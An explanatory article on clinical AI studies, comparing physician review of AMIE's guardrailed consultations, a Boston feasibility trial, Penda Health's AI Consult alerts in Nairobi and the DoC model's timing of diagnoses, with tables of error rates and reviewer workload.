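The test used 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. Actors played each scenario three times by text chat, once with AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes without knowing whether AI or a clinician had written them, and other physicians judged the results.

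| Result in the 60 scenarios | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct (automated rating) | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Favourable overall rating after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

AMIE's lead over the clinicians probably overstates its advantage. Physicians usually discuss diagnoses during a consultation, and those in the study had no training in withholding them or in working by text chat. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of clinicians' ordinary performance.

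### What the reviewers changed and missed

The reviewing physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. They saw a clinically important reason to change the plan in half the cases. But the independent physicians considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only 30 cases. Of the other 30, the reviewer had not edited the message properly in 26, and the interview had not produced enough information in four.

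The reviewers' edits to AMIE's notes improved the diagnosis in four cases and made it worse in 13. With notes by early-career physicians, edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of cases. AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, which may partly explain the difference. The reviewers and the judges may also have disagreed about what a good note should contain. Still, a reviewer can do as much harm by changing a correct diagnosis as by approving a wrong one.

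Reviewers were better at correcting false statements than at adding missing information. They consistently removed details that AMIE had invented or got wrong, which they could check against the transcript. But in the ulcer case, the plan they approved did not specify a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes many ulcers, while the comparison groups' plans did. An omission, like a cancer with a falsely low score, gives the reviewer nothing to check.

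AMIE's notes were also much longer than the clinicians', and reviewers said editing was mentally demanding. Shorter notes might make review easier, but they could leave out a detail that would have revealed an error.

### AMIE with real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice. The patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike the guardrailed version, it told patients their possible diagnoses, in tentative terms.

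A physician watched every chat live and could stop it, but never had to. Supervising physicians spoke to patients three times, once to rule out an emergency by asking about symptoms, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and the first diagnosis on the list matched it for 55. Researchers took the final diagnosis from the patients' records eight weeks later. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed it, so it rested on the judgement of clinicians, some of whom had seen AMIE's list. If the list influenced them, AMIE would look more accurate than it was. Physicians who compared AMIE's treatment plans with the clinicians' plans, without knowing which were which, found no significant difference in safety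 but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

Live supervision occupied a physician for the whole chat and a discussion afterwards, so it could not save physician time. The clinicians who later saw the patients were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to review either. These clinicians still saw the patients themselves, but in a service that relied on sign-off, a physician who approved a note without reading it would remove the only human check.

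The study had no comparison group, and it excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes a larger, ongoing nationwide randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. Google DeepMind has also announced an "AI co-clinician", which supports patients while doctors keep authority over their care. The Decoder reports that experienced doctors were still better at identifying critical warning signs in simulations.

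### An AI that checks clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most clinicians are clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the electronic record each time a clinician finishes an important section, such as the history or the diagnosis. A green tick means the tool found no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can keep the original decision.

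*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians the tool between January and April 2025. The study covered 20,589 visits with AI Consult and 18,990 without it. These add up to 39,579, but the paper's summary gives 39,849. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits.

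| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History or examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The table covers the main period, from March onwards. Its error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

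Even with the tool, half of the visits had a treatment error by this standard. The standard is imprecise, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The raters also saw only the records, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff helped write it.

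### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. It also ran AI Consult silently for clinicians without access, to see how many alerts they would have received. At first, the share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. By the end of the study, it had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool but was still about 40% among the others.

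Penda first had to make the alerts faster and better timed. An early design checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. Penda moved the checks earlier, cut the average response time to under three seconds, and stopped issuing red alerts for minor gaps in the history.

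It then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians who ignored alerts, and showed them how they compared with their peers. In the first month, before this campaign, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that installs a similar tool without the coaching may therefore see little benefit.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but barely changed among those without it.

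Alerts can still fail in the most serious cases. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. This happened early in the study, when alerts did not appear reliably, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen the red alerts.

### Checking every case or answering alerts

The physicians who review AMIE's consultations judge a finished account of a patient they have never met. They see every case, but they read the AI's diagnosis before forming their own opinion, which makes automation bias more likely. Penda's clinicians have met the patient and usually made a decision before an alert appears. They can compare the alert with what they saw and heard, and they need to consider the AI's advice only when it flags a concern.

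With selected alerts, the AI misses many errors, so a clinician who took a green check as approval would often be wrong. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. Errors in the choice of tests were about as common after green checks as after red ones.

AMIE's design could save physician time, unlike Penda's, which added to it. Vedadi and colleagues report review time only as a share of the length of text consultations in an earlier AMIE study, so an hourly estimate depends on an assumed length for a full consultation. The last column below also assumes that the physician personally carries out the follow-up consultations requested in 6.7% of cases.

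| Assumed length of a full consultation | Full consultations per hour | Reviews per hour | Reviews per hour, with follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 6.7 | 6 |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |

One physician could therefore handle about 50% more patients than by consulting directly. This estimate leaves out the time needed to search a patient's earlier records, order tests, answer replies to the message and deal with interruptions, as well as the spare capacity that keeps queues short. It also assumes that the physician reviews as well in the sixth hour as in the first. Because reviewers in the study often approved messages that needed better editing, a service that wanted safer decisions might have to give reviewers more time per case.

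At Penda, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. If those medians were averages, a clinician would see 3.7 patients an hour with the tool instead of 4.6. The extra time went mostly to visits with many checks, where clinicians with the tool also made fewer treatment errors.

A service could combine the designs by asking a physician to review only visits that end in red. If these made up 20% of visits and each review took nine minutes, one physician could cover about 33 visits an hour. But the physician would miss any errors in visits that ended in yellow or green.

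### When to commit to a diagnosis

A conversational system also has to decide when it has enough information to make a diagnosis. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small language model to follow conversations between emergency crews and patients. After every two utterances, the model either defers a diagnosis or names one, which it can change later.

The training scores reward a correct first diagnosis, an early one, and answers that stay correct. They penalise any diagnosis at the start of the conversation, when the evidence still fits many conditions. The total scores under the published settings are as follows.

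| What the system does | Score |
|---|---|
| Names the right diagnosis soon after the opening and keeps it | Close to +2 |
| Names the right diagnosis during the opening and keeps it | +1 |
| Names the right diagnosis only at the end | 0 |
| Never names a diagnosis | −3.5 |
| Names a wrong diagnosis after the opening and keeps it | −5.5 |
| Names a wrong diagnosis during the opening and keeps it | −6.5 |

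Under the penalties the researchers chose for training the model, giving a diagnosis at the end of a conversation scores better on average than giving none if the diagnosis has more than a 36% chance of being right. A service that considered wrong diagnoses more dangerous could set a higher threshold.

Committing to a diagnosis too early reduced accuracy. A version trained only on complete conversations was right 75% of the time after seeing the whole conversation, but its first diagnosis was right only 51% of the time. With the new training, the first diagnosis was right 77% of the time, even though it came on average after only 22% of the conversation.

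A clinician with emergency medical training reviewed the new system's answers in 60 simulated emergencies and rated 35 sets of answers as helpful, five as neutral and 20 as harmful. The main problem with the 25 sets that were not helpful was a wrong diagnosis in 11, bad timing in six, no diagnosis in four and a change after the first answer in four. These ratings are one person's opinions, and the clinician could see the correct diagnoses when making them. When the same clinician diagnosed the cases unaided, their first answers were less accurate than the system's (68% against 75% in the run they reviewed), but by the end they were more accurate (90% against 80%).

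Emergency crews may have to act before the conversation is over, but Guardrailed AMIE can keep asking questions until its confidence is high enough or it reaches the interview's length limit, because the patient hears no diagnosis until a physician has reviewed the case. Waiting for that review could be dangerous for someone with a bleeding ulcer, so a service that used the system would also need to sort finished interviews by urgency.
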